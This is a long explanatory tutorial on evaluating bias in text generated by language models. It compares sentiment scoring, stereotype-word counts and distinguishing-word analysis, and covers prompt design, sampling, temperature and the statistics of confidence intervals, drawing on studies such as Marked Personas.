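# Assessing bias in language models with sentiment, stereotype frequency and descriptor distribution together

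## Why one measure of bias is not enough

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use these models to draft stories, job references, customer profiles and chatbot personalities, so much of the output describes people. Bias in generated text means that a model portrays social groups in systematically different ways. A pattern that runs through hundreds of texts about Asian women, but is missing from hundreds about White men, establishes bias in a way that a single odd sentence about an Asian woman does not.

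Biased portrayals of social groups can cause representational harm, which Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define as the "perpetuation of denigrating and subordinating attitudes towards a social group". Their survey includes slurs, stereotypes, misrepresentation and the exclusion of some groups in this category. Allocative harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a model that screens résumés passes over applicants from one group. The same system can cause both. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that keep women invisible in leadership and high-prestige professions and also contribute to unfair hiring. A model can write evenly about everyone and still rank job applicants unfairly, so measuring portrayal alone is not enough to detect allocative harm.

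Language can cause representational harm without being insulting. In September 2023, Meta launched AI-powered profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, was a "proud Black queer momma of two" who loved Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stereotypically Yours* that the profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut the profiles down. The details in Liv's description are all friendly, so a filter for abusive language would have allowed them.

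It is harder to say whether every difference between groups is a fault. Claire and colleagues point to two rival ideas of fairness, one in which a system should behave identically across groups and one in which its behaviour should vary with the group. A companion chatbot that answers the same way whatever race it is asked to take on may be falling back on the habits of the dominant group. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) judge differences according to the task. They expect groups to differ when a model simulates survey answers, because real groups hold different opinions, but not when it writes self-descriptions, because there is little evidence that race and gender alone set real people's self-descriptions apart. This distinction seems sensible for texts about invented people, but it won't settle every case. The 12 users whom Claire and colleagues interviewed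 disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes.

### Tone, known stereotypes and word choice

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is overall, whoever it is about. A scorer, which can be a word list, a classifier or a judging model, gives each text a number or label. The averages show how warmly the model writes overall and whether it writes less warmly about some groups than others.

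Stereotype frequency is how often texts about a group contain an association that researchers have already documented as a stereotype of that group. It measures only these known associations, and the result depends on whether it is calculated as a share of words or a share of texts. For example, suppose ten texts contain ten stereotype words in total. Those words make up the same share of all words however they are distributed, but the share of texts containing one is 100% if each text has one and 10% if a single text has all ten.

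Descriptor distribution compares the relative frequency of every descriptive word in texts about one group with its relative frequency in texts about another. It is the broadest of the three measures because it tests for any systematic difference in wording, and nobody has to decide in advance which words matter.

Surveys by Gallegos and colleagues and by Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, 2025) divide metrics for generated text into those that rely on a classifier, those that look words up in a ready-made list, and those that compare distributions. These categories only loosely match the measures above, since some sentiment scorers are themselves word lists.

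The way a developer trains a model affects what each of these measures detects. A base model has learned only to predict text, much of it from the internet, and it inherits the stereotypes in that text. Developers then shape its behaviour with further training, called alignment. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses similar preferences without a separate reward model. Some developers also train on written principles, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that RLHF and training on written principles have reduced overt toxicity. But a model that no longer insults anybody can still describe groups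 differently, in which case a measure of tone is misleading.

### The Marked Personas study

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied something close to all three measures to one set of texts, and the results did not agree.

Cheng and colleagues started from markedness, a term from linguistics. English marks the plural of a noun with an -s and leaves the singular unmarked, so the singular is the default. Later writers applied the idea to people. American texts often label people who are not White by race but typically don't label White people, and masculinity tends to be the default gender. Writers usually mention the identity of a marked group and leave out that of an unmarked group, which they treat as the default. Which group is unmarked varies with place and language. For English-language models that learned from web text, Cheng and colleagues chose White and man as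 the unmarked groups.

The method came from a 2022 experiment in which Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea asked Black and White Americans, recruited online, to describe themselves both as they were and as if they had another racial identity. Descriptions of an imagined Black self contained the most stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues gave the same request, along with variants in wording and length, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

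Each model response is called a persona. The personas cover 15 groups, formed by crossing five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Each of the two models responded to six prompts 15 times per group, which gave 90 personas per group from each model and 2,700 in all. The human-written texts cover only Black and White identities, so the comparison with human writing is limited to those identities.

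The sentiment scorer VADER rates text from -1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. It gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 (standard deviation 0.27) and GPT-3.5's an average of 0.93 (standard deviation 0.15). These high averages cover the personas of all groups, and Cheng and colleagues do not report a sentiment gap, the difference between one group's average and another's. Their figures show that the models wrote warmly overall, but not that they wrote equally warmly about every group. GPT-3.5's average was also so close to the maximum that it left little room for a gap to appear.

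For the stereotype count, Cheng and colleagues took lists of Black and White stereotypes from work by the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau. They computed the average percentage of words in each persona that appear on a list. By this count, the models stereotyped more than people did. When they checked which words had produced the result, they found that eleven words on the Black list, among them "criminal", "violent", "lazy" and "uneducated", never occurred in the generated personas. The models used only the words on the list that seem positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", while the human writers used a wider range.

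GPT-3.5's White personas contained a higher rate of words from the Black stereotype list than its Black personas did. One of them begins "A white man is generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair." The count is correct, but it would be absurd to conclude that the White personas contain more stereotypes of Black people. "Athletic" is a stereotype when it is applied to Black people as a group, but a list of single words counts it in any context. Cheng and colleagues found the same reversal in ChatGPT, which they tested separately. The other lists did not fail in this way. When they compared two versions of GPT-3.5, words from the Asian, White and Middle Eastern lists were each most common in the personas of the matching group. Someone who had only the count for the Black list would not have known that it was misleading.

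The word comparison needed no list. For each marked group, Cheng and colleagues used a log-odds statistic to find the words that set its personas apart from those of the unmarked group. A group such as Black women had to stand out on both sides: a word counted only if it distinguished their personas from the White ones and also from those of men. The words that came out follow well-worn lines:

- For Black women, GPT-4's distinguishing words include "strength", "resilience", "beautiful" and "crown".
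- For Asian women they include "petite", "almondshaped" (the software strips hyphens), "delicate" and "silky".
- For Latina women they include "vibrant", "curves" and "rhythm".
- For Middle Eastern people of any gender they include "headscarf", "religious" and "traditional".
- For nonbinary people they include "identity", "norms" and "expectations", words about gender itself.

White personas stood out by "blue", "blonde" and "freckles", and in GPT-3.5's case by the word "good".

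Cheng and colleagues connect the words "petite", "smooth" and "almondshaped" with Western media portrayals of Asian women as exotic, submissive and hypersexualised. The finding is easy to misquote because "exotic" is part of this interpretation, not one of the top words that the study lists for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The interpretation draws on scholarship on race and media, so a critic could dispute it while accepting the statistics that identified the words.

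Sentiment scoring could not have detected this bias, because the average sentiment of the distinguishing words was 0.05, nearly neutral, and none of them scored below zero. The list of Black stereotypes did not capture it either. Cheng and colleagues' main example of what the list fails to capture is a GPT-4 persona of a Black woman whose eyes hold "an unspoken strength and resilience" and whose hair is a crown from "generations of strong Black women".

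As a check, they trained a classifier to recognise each group's personas after removing pronouns and explicit references to race, ethnicity and gender. It reached an accuracy of 0.96 on GPT-4's texts and 0.92 on GPT-3.5's. These figures may make the result look stronger than it is, because in a test of one group against all the rest, a classifier that always answers "the rest" is right about fourteen times in fifteen when the groups are of equal size. Two other ways of ranking words, the classifier's own weights and a measure of divergence between texts, provide better support because they turned up many of the same words.

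The lists of distinguishing words also include many uninformative ones. "Or", "could" and "be" distinguish White personas, and "an" distinguishes Asian ones, presumably because English requires "an Asian". Statistical significance shows that a word's use differs between groups, but a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Positive stereotyping

A positive stereotype credits people with a favourable trait because of the group they belong to. Whether this counts as stereotyping depends on the definition. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotyping as "negative, generally immutable abstractions about a labeled social group", which would exclude most of what the Marked Personas study found. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, say stereotyping can be positive, negative or neutral in tone. They define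 it as treating members of a group as alike, as different from others, and as authentic members only if they have the stereotyped trait. They also list glorification as a form of demeaning, with the example of telling a group that its members are so brave in the face of so much adversity.

The wider definition of a stereotype, which doesn't require a negative tone, works better here. Requiring a negative tone would make stereotype frequency partly a second measure of sentiment, so both measures would miss the same biases.

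It is still unclear whether praise does harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health, and argue that praising resilience makes the hardship behind it look normal. That research concerns women who live with the expectation. The Marked Personas study did not measure how such personas affect readers, so the evidence of harm from the generated text itself is indirect. There is some evidence that readers notice positivity and stereotyping in generated personas. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) describes a survey in which people compared ten AI-generated personas with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction who were new to persona writing. Readers found the AI-generated personas clearer and more informative, but also significantly more positive and more stereotypical, which made them seem unrealistic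 and generic.

Cheng and colleagues tentatively suggest that human feedback may explain why models use stereotypes that sound positive, such as "resilient". OpenAI had described training some models on human demonstrations and ratings, and the closest criterion to stereotyping on its published rating rubric was "Denigrates a protected class". "Resilient" is not denigrating, so a rater following the rubric would let it pass. The models they tested differ from the ones OpenAI documented, however, so they note that this mechanism is unproven. They also found that GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black personas. These words may be traces of an attempt to counter old stereotypes. If so, the attempt backfires a little, because calling only women independent still implies that their independence is unusual.

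Newer results fit the guess. Kumar and colleagues at the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI gave seven models sentences with a blank to fill with the name of a group. On race, the models refused 13.6% of the prompts with a negative descriptor and 3.4% of those with a positive one. On caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%, so a model might refuse to name the "polluted" caste but readily name the "pure" one. When the models answered, they almost always gave the stereotyped answer, whether the descriptor was negative or positive. The experiment did not compare the same model before and after alignment training, so it does not show that alignment caused the asymmetry, though that is a reasonable inference.

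### The pattern in later models

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, and compared 1,512 generated personas with the self-descriptions of 126 people. The personas were more positive than the self-descriptions for every racial group, and the gap was largest for minorities. On one sentiment scorer, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, against 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote about themselves. But the words that distinguished minority personas from White ones included "resilience" and "jazz" for Black personas, "heritage" and "kimchi" for Asian ones, and "abuela" and "salsa" for Hispanic ones. Human participants of every race most often used words such as "people", "work" and "family". A reviewer who saw only the sentiment scores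 would miss this difference and might conclude that the models were biased in favour of Hispanic people.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in 10 languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers identified invented attributes that appeared at least twice as often as usual, then asked 247 people in the UK which of these associations reinforce a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. For example, Jewish characters were disproportionately likely to work in finance in stories from 12 of the 23 models. A single story about a Jewish banker is not evidence of bias, so a scorer that reads one text at a time will miss this pattern. Meanwhile, a recent Claude Opus model scores 99.7% on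 BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes.

The same study shows the risk of relying on word differences alone. Only 15% of the associations it found counted as harmful. Most of the others were associations such as older characters being retired.

### What each measure misses

Other comparisons of bias metrics also support using more than one, though most cover different metrics from the ones here. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared metrics based on the probability a model assigns to a sentence with metrics based on whether it classifies one sentence as following from another. They found a very low correlation between the two kinds and recommend using both, together with tests on real tasks. *Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier work in which different metrics gave conflicting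 results for the same model.

The scorer can also create a difference by itself. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports results from four scorers on sentences from balanced templates, which should produce equal scores across groups. The scorer for gendered wording showed the largest differences. Sentiment showed a small difference, regard (how favourably a text presents the group it describes) a smaller one, and toxicity none. An evaluator who used only one of these scorers would have mistaken its behaviour for a property of the text.

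The word comparison caught what the other measures missed, but it can't replace them because it removes whatever the two groups' texts share. If a model calls both Black and White men athletic, the comparison shows no difference, while the stereotype count still includes the word. If a model becomes hostile towards everybody in the same terms, only the sentiment score will change.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What covers the gap |
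|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Overall tone, and differences in average tone between groups | Stereotypes in warm or neutral words | Stereotype frequency for documented associations, descriptor distribution for the others |
| Stereotype frequency | How often specific, documented associations appear | Any association that is not on the list | Descriptor distribution |
| Descriptor distribution | Any systematic difference in wording between two groups' texts | Associations equally common in both groups' texts, and whether the wording is kind or hostile | Stereotype frequency for the shared associations, sentiment for the tone |

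## Collecting the texts: prompts, groups and sample size

An evaluator testing whether a model describes two groups differently must first choose the groups, the writing task, the prompt wording and the number of texts, and these choices can reverse the result.

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, demonstrated this with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that continue whatever text they receive. They gave GPT-2 the openings of sentences about different groups, drew 20 continuations of each and scored the results with automatic tools. Then they divided one group's average score by another's, so a ratio of 1 means that the two groups scored the same. Changing one choice at a time gave these ratios (a token is a word or piece of a word):

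| What changed | Score and groups | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Sentiment, female to male | 1.03 with VADER | 0.94 with DistilBERT |
| Prompt set | Toxicity, female to male | 1.27 with short templates | 1.07 with openings from Wikipedia |
| Text length | Toxicity, Sikhism to Hinduism | 18 at 10 tokens | 3.8 at 40 tokens |
| Texts kept | Toxicity, Hispanic and Latino to European American | 1.32 for the most toxic text | 1.05 for the ten most toxic |

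The two sentiment scorers gave opposite results for which gender GPT-2 wrote about more warmly, although both ratios are so close to 1 that chance may explain the difference. Two toxicity scorers differed much more on GPT-3, giving ratios of 1.83 and 0.85 for the same texts. Some of the texts that a scorer labelled toxic weren't hostile to the group, such as one in which a bride is the victim of a violent crime.

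The ratio of 18 is less alarming than it looks, because a ratio becomes very large whenever its denominator is close to zero. The difference between two averages is safer to report. Current models also write very differently from GPT-2, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The effects still support the advice of Akyürek and colleagues to report results for several prompt sets, sampling settings, metrics and scorers side by side, and to have people check a subsample.

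### Paired prompts and the comparison group

Paired prompts are identical except for the group they name or signal. "Write a short story about a Black nurse" and the same request about a White nurse make a pair. If the second prompt asked for a White lawyer instead, differences between the stories could come from either the race or the job. Developers also use paired prompts. Since February 2025, Anthropic has reported political bias tests that give its Claude models requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives.

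The comparison group needs as much thought as the group under study. English writers usually don't mention that a person is White, so a prompt that says "White" is unusual text. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial group names into templates such as "It was a splendid show of {race} heritage" and had language models classify each sentence's sentiment. On one of their three sets of templates, most models mistook positive or neutral sentences about White people for negative ones more often than they did for the average group.

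Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real bias against White people. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that the models handled the phrase poorly because it was rare in their training text. Their models were classifying text, not writing it, but the same problem could affect any prompt that states a trait people usually leave unstated.

An evaluator can check whether the group label itself affects the stories by adding a third version of each prompt that names no group. If "a nurse" and "a White nurse" lead to noticeably different stories, the label may be having an effect. The version without a label can't replace the White one, because the model may then write about a nurse of any race.

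### Naming a group or signalling it

A prompt can also convey identity without stating it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses details associated with a group, such as wrinkles for old age. Other tests use names, or present the same message in two dialects, a technique called matched-guise probing. Indirect signals are closer to how identity comes up in many real conversations, but the model may misread them, whereas an explicit label makes clear which group the evaluator means.

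Lutz and colleagues measured how much this choice affects stereotyping. They asked five open models for self-descriptions and social media bios, and varied two features of the prompt:

- **How it conveyed the group.** It used a plain phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), category labels (race "Hispanic", gender "female") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").
- **How it assigned the role.** It told the model "You are" this person, asked it to think of such a person, or set up an interview in which the person had already answered questions about their identity.

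Combining these features gave nine types of prompt. With two wordings of each type, 15 groups and 100 responses per combination, each model produced 27,000 texts per task. The researchers then counted each group's distinguishing words, using the method of the Marked Personas study.

Names and interviews both reduced the number of distinguishing words in every model. Using a name instead of a plain phrase removed about 14 of these words for Llama-3.3-70B and about 4 for OLMo-2-7B. Using an interview instead of "You are" removed about 12 for Llama and 3.5 for OLMo. The share of stereotyped descriptions also fell. Fewer Black personas described themselves with words such as "resilience" and "strength", and fewer personas from all the non-White groups used words such as "heritage" and "culture".

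Names may reduce stereotyping partly because models don't always recognise the group a name signals. Lutz and colleagues noticed that models sometimes took surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, so that "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" became a history enthusiast from Paris. But unrecognised names can't explain the whole result, because the interview format also reduced stereotyping, even though most of its prompts stated race and gender outright.

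An evaluator who used only names would therefore report less bias in the same model than one who used only labels. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found more broadly that names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit labels led to different conclusions about how models treat the same groups in requests about health, salaries and legal matters. It makes sense to report results for each kind of signal separately, and to use several names per group so that the result doesn't depend on one. Lutz and colleagues used ten surnames for each racial or ethnic group.

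### Choosing the writing task

Evaluators have asked models to complete sentences, invent personas, tell stories and draft reference letters. Kumar and colleagues point out that most bias benchmarks use only one kind of task. One kind would be enough if a model that did well on it also did well on the others.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a standard benchmark for gender and occupation bias with three realistic tasks. They call their approach RUTEd, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". For the benchmark, they gave a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured how likely it was to continue with a male word or a female one. For the realistic tasks, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary product user who has it, and a short paragraph about such a person for an English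 learner. The prompts left the person's gender open, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly female workers and half with mostly male ones, and collected at least 30 texts per occupation and task from each model.

For each occupation, let p_m be the share of male texts and p_f the share of female texts. Let p_s be the share that match the majority gender in that occupation, and p_a the share that go against it. Lum and colleagues averaged three quantities over all the occupations:

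- **Neutrality** is the average of |p_m − p_f|, the distance from an even split in either direction.
- **Skew** is the average of p_m − p_f, which is positive if the model favours men overall.
- **Stereotype** is the average of p_s − p_a, which is positive if the model tends to follow the existing majorities.

These metrics can give different results for the same texts. A model that always followed each occupation's majority gender would score 1, the maximum, on neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew, because its male and female occupations would cancel out.

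The study covered nine models from the Llama-2, Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral families. The benchmark requires word probabilities, which GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide, so the comparison with it included only seven models. Lum and colleagues ranked these models by each metric and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Across the three metrics and three tasks, the correlations with the benchmark ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The benchmark did not identify the least biased model in any of these nine comparisons. The realistic tasks did not predict each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18 for the three pairs of tasks.

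With only seven models, even a correlation of 0.57 could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The result supports the conclusion that the benchmark is unproven as a substitute for the realistic tasks more than the conclusion that it is useless. Lum and colleagues also did not validate the realistic tasks against what real users ask for.

More recently, *BiAxisBias* (2026) found similar results. The ranking order of 9 of 28 pairs of models changed depending on which of four types of task the evaluator used. Rewording the prompts mostly didn't change the overall rankings.

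Bias tests should cover the tasks that people will use the model for, and the results should be reported separately for each task. A company that wants help with reference letters should collect reference letters. Lum and colleagues' 2024 draft of *Bias in Language Models* singles out Wan and colleagues' study of generated reference letters as the recent work closest to the ideal. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test everything, but it can pick several common tasks and limit its conclusions to them.

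### Wording, temperature and length

Small changes in wording usually matter less than a change of task, but there are exceptions. When Lutz and colleagues compared their two wordings, the number of distinguishing words changed significantly in only one of the five models. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, found a much larger effect when they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate the average intelligence of people at various map coordinates. The model refused 10% of requests with the original prompt and 61% when they reversed the scale so that 0 meant the highest intelligence. Another model, Jev-1.14, answered every request under both versions.

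Those figures come from a rating task, so they don't measure how often rewording would change refusals in stories or personas. They are still a good reason to write several versions of each prompt, because a result that appears under only one wording may be due to that wording.

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0 the model nearly always picks the likeliest one, and at higher values its texts vary more. The effect on bias has no consistent direction:

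- Akyürek and colleagues found that for short continuations, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed which gender received the more toxic text.
- In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Nepali culture, models' average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature went from 0 to 1. Bias in generated text showed no steady trend.
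- In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the rate of bias in code written by Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.51 to 0.43 over the same range.

The sensible temperature for collecting texts is the one that users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to 0 to stop the results fluctuating, unless the evaluator wants to study the model's behaviour at 0, because the change alters how the model behaves and can even increase the variation between questions. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 series reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1, according to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026).

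The texts about both groups also need to be the same length. A longer text has more places where a stereotype could appear, so if a model wrote more about one group, a larger share of that group's texts could contain one just because they were longer. The evaluator can request a fixed number of words in the prompt and should record how many the model wrote.

### Removing labels and logging refusals

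A model asked to describe an Asian woman will often repeat the word "Asian". If the evaluator leaves the word in, it will rank near the top of the list of distinguishing words, which shows only that the prompt contained it. Lutz and colleagues therefore replaced the labels, names and pronouns that the model repeated from the prompt with a neutral placeholder.

This doesn't remove every label. "Chinese", "African" and "Latina" remained among their most frequent distinguishing words, because their prompts had used other terms. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether such words count as labels or as descriptions, and apply the same rule to every group. The replacements are best made in a copy, since a regard scorer may need the words that identify whom the text is about.

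A study needs to record refusals separately. Anthropic's political test looks at how often a chatbot refuses as well as how it engages with opposing views, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). For each prompt and group, researchers can log whether the model answered fully, answered in part, refused, or dropped its assigned role. Deleting the failures without counting them can hide a difference between groups, and refusals can also change the scores of the texts that remain.

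In the persona-prompting study, Lutz and colleagues excluded responses in which the model refused or described itself as an AI. For Gemma-3-27B, these made up as much as 100% of responses for some combinations of prompt and group, particularly with interviews and nonbinary personas. The interview format reduced stereotyping in the texts they kept, but it left few or no texts from this model for some groups.

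### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Suppose a developer wants to compare how versions 1 and 2 of a model write about two groups, X and Y. The developer prepares 500 paired prompts. For every prompt, each version writes one 100-word text about X and one about Y. That makes 500 texts, or 50,000 words, per group and version, and 2,000 texts in total. For now, assume that neither version refuses anything.

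These texts are a sample of what the model could write, and another 500 prompts would give slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the developer repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval for an average extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of independent texts. For example, if about half of 500 independent texts have some feature, the interval extends about 4.4 percentage points in each direction. Halving that margin would take four times as many texts.

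Paired prompts can make the interval for a gap between groups narrower. A prompt about a funeral will lead to sad texts about both X and Y, and subtracting one score from the other removes the sadness they share. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. If the two groups' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions.

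Some measures, including many comparisons of word frequencies, have no simple formula for their standard error. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. In the invented example it works like this:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every prompt drawn, take all the texts that belong to it, for both groups and both versions.
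3. Calculate the measure again from these texts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but useful for more complicated estimates. In either case, the calculation has to treat the prompt as the unit, because texts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Resampling texts one by one treats them as independent and usually makes the interval too narrow. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *evalci* (2026) describes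 a free Python library that calculates intervals for paired and grouped data.

### The cost of reusing prompts

Writing 500 good prompts takes time, so the developer in the invented example might write only 20 and sample each one 25 times. This also gives 500 texts per group, but they contain less information than texts from 500 different prompts.

How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which measures how alike texts from the same prompt are. At 0 they are no more alike than texts from different prompts, and at 1 they all have the same score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, for m texts per prompt:

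design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Dividing 500 by 2.2 gives an effective sample size of about 227. Confidence intervals are then about one and a half times as wide as they would be with 500 independent texts.

Adding new prompts increases the effective sample size more than collecting more texts from the same prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that when one item is rated repeatedly, its effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the ratings. The same limit applies to texts from one prompt. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is at most 20 per prompt, or 400 for all 20 prompts, even if the developer collects a million texts.

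An intraclass correlation of 0.05 is fairly low. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) used 120 prompts to ask four AI systems for recommendations of estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether each of the 2,400 responses named a person. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. At that correlation, the invented developer's 500 texts would be equivalent to about 70 independent ones.

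That study did not measure bias, and a gap between groups may behave differently. For a gap, the relevant correlation is between paired differences, which is how *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates it when comparing two models. This correlation may be lower because pairing can remove much of what texts from the same prompt share. Even a low correlation can still matter when each cluster contains many items. In one of that paper's comparisons, a correlation of about 0.0002 gave a design effect of 1.19 because each subject category contained about 860 questions on average.

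A confidence interval applies only to the kind of prompts the evaluator sampled. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states this limit for its own bootstrap, which does not cover other models, datasets or families of prompts. If all 500 prompts in the invented example asked for reference letters, the interval would not apply to bedtime stories, even if it were very narrow.

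## Measuring tone: sentiment and regard

After collecting the texts, the evaluator scores their tone. Sentiment scorers are usually word lists or trained classifiers. The two make different mistakes, and these carry over into any comparison between groups.

### How a word list scores a text

Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, combined a list of rated words with five rules of grammar and emphasis, and designed the result for posts on social media. The list also covers emoticons, abbreviations such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh". Ten people rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), according to a tutorial by Socius. VADER scores a text in three steps:

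1. It looks up the rating of each word. Words that are not on the list count as zero.
2. It adjusts the ratings using the rules. For example, "very" strengthens the words just after it, and "not" reverses them.
3. It adds the ratings to get a total, x, and converts this to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15).

In the sentence "VADER is very smart, handsome, and funny", VADER rates "smart" 1.7, "handsome" 2.2 and "funny" 1.9, for a total of 5.8. "Very" raises the total to about 6.37, which the formula converts to 0.85. This matches the sample output of vader-sentiment, a JavaScript version of the tool. Researchers often treat scores of 0.5 or more as positive and −0.5 or less as negative, the thresholds given in vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*.

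The third step compresses the differences between long, warm texts. Ten words rated 2 total 20 and score 0.98, while twenty such words score 0.995. A model could therefore praise one group twice as much as another and produce a gap of only about 0.01. This ceiling probably contributed to the very high averages in the Marked Personas study. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results reduces the problem.

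Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER classified the sentiment of tweets more accurately than individual human raters did. VADER's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the raters. Tweets are short and often openly emotional, so this result may not carry over to reference letters.

### How a trained classifier scores a text

To build a classifier, developers usually start with an existing language model such as Google's BERT, which converts a sentence into a list of numbers that represent its content. They add a final layer that turns those numbers into the probability that the sentence is positive. They then train the model on thousands of sentences that people have labelled, adjusting it to bring its probabilities closer to the labels.

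A classifier can take context into account. "Predictable" is a complaint about a film and a compliment about a car's brakes, but a word list gives it the same rating in both cases. However, the classifier's output measures confidence, not intensity. A score of 0.99 means the text is almost certainly positive, and a mildly pleasant sentence can score as high as an ecstatic one.

Classifiers can also learn prejudice from their training data. If most of the training sentences that mention a group are negative, the group's name alone may lower the score. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) guards against this by using three scorers: Google's commercial sentiment service, a BERT classifier, and a simple word-list scorer. The word-list scorer counts positive words, p, and negative words, n, and gives a score of p / (p +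 n), or 0.5 if the text contains neither.

The BERT classifier correctly labelled 92.7% of the sentences in a standard test, and the word list 69.6%. On 100 generated sentences, their correlations with human ratings were closer together, at 0.79 and 0.67. The correlation for Google's service was 0.75. The list contains no group names, so mentioning a group can't in itself lower a text's score. A difference that appears under all three scorers is less likely to come from bias in one of them.

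### The gap between group averages

The simplest comparison is the sentiment gap between two groups' averages. In the invented example, the developer scores 500 texts per group from each version with VADER and gets these results:

| Invented example | Average for X | Average for Y | Standard deviation | Gap (Y − X), with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 ± 0.043 |
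| Version 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.02 ± 0.031 |

The margin for version 1 is 1.96 × √(0.35²/500 + 0.35²/500) = 0.043. This formula does not account for the pairing of the prompts, so the true margin could be narrower.

Version 1 clearly wrote less warmly about X. The interval for version 2 runs from −0.011 to 0.051. This is consistent with no gap but also with a gap of 0.05, so it doesn't show that version 2 writes equally warmly about both groups.

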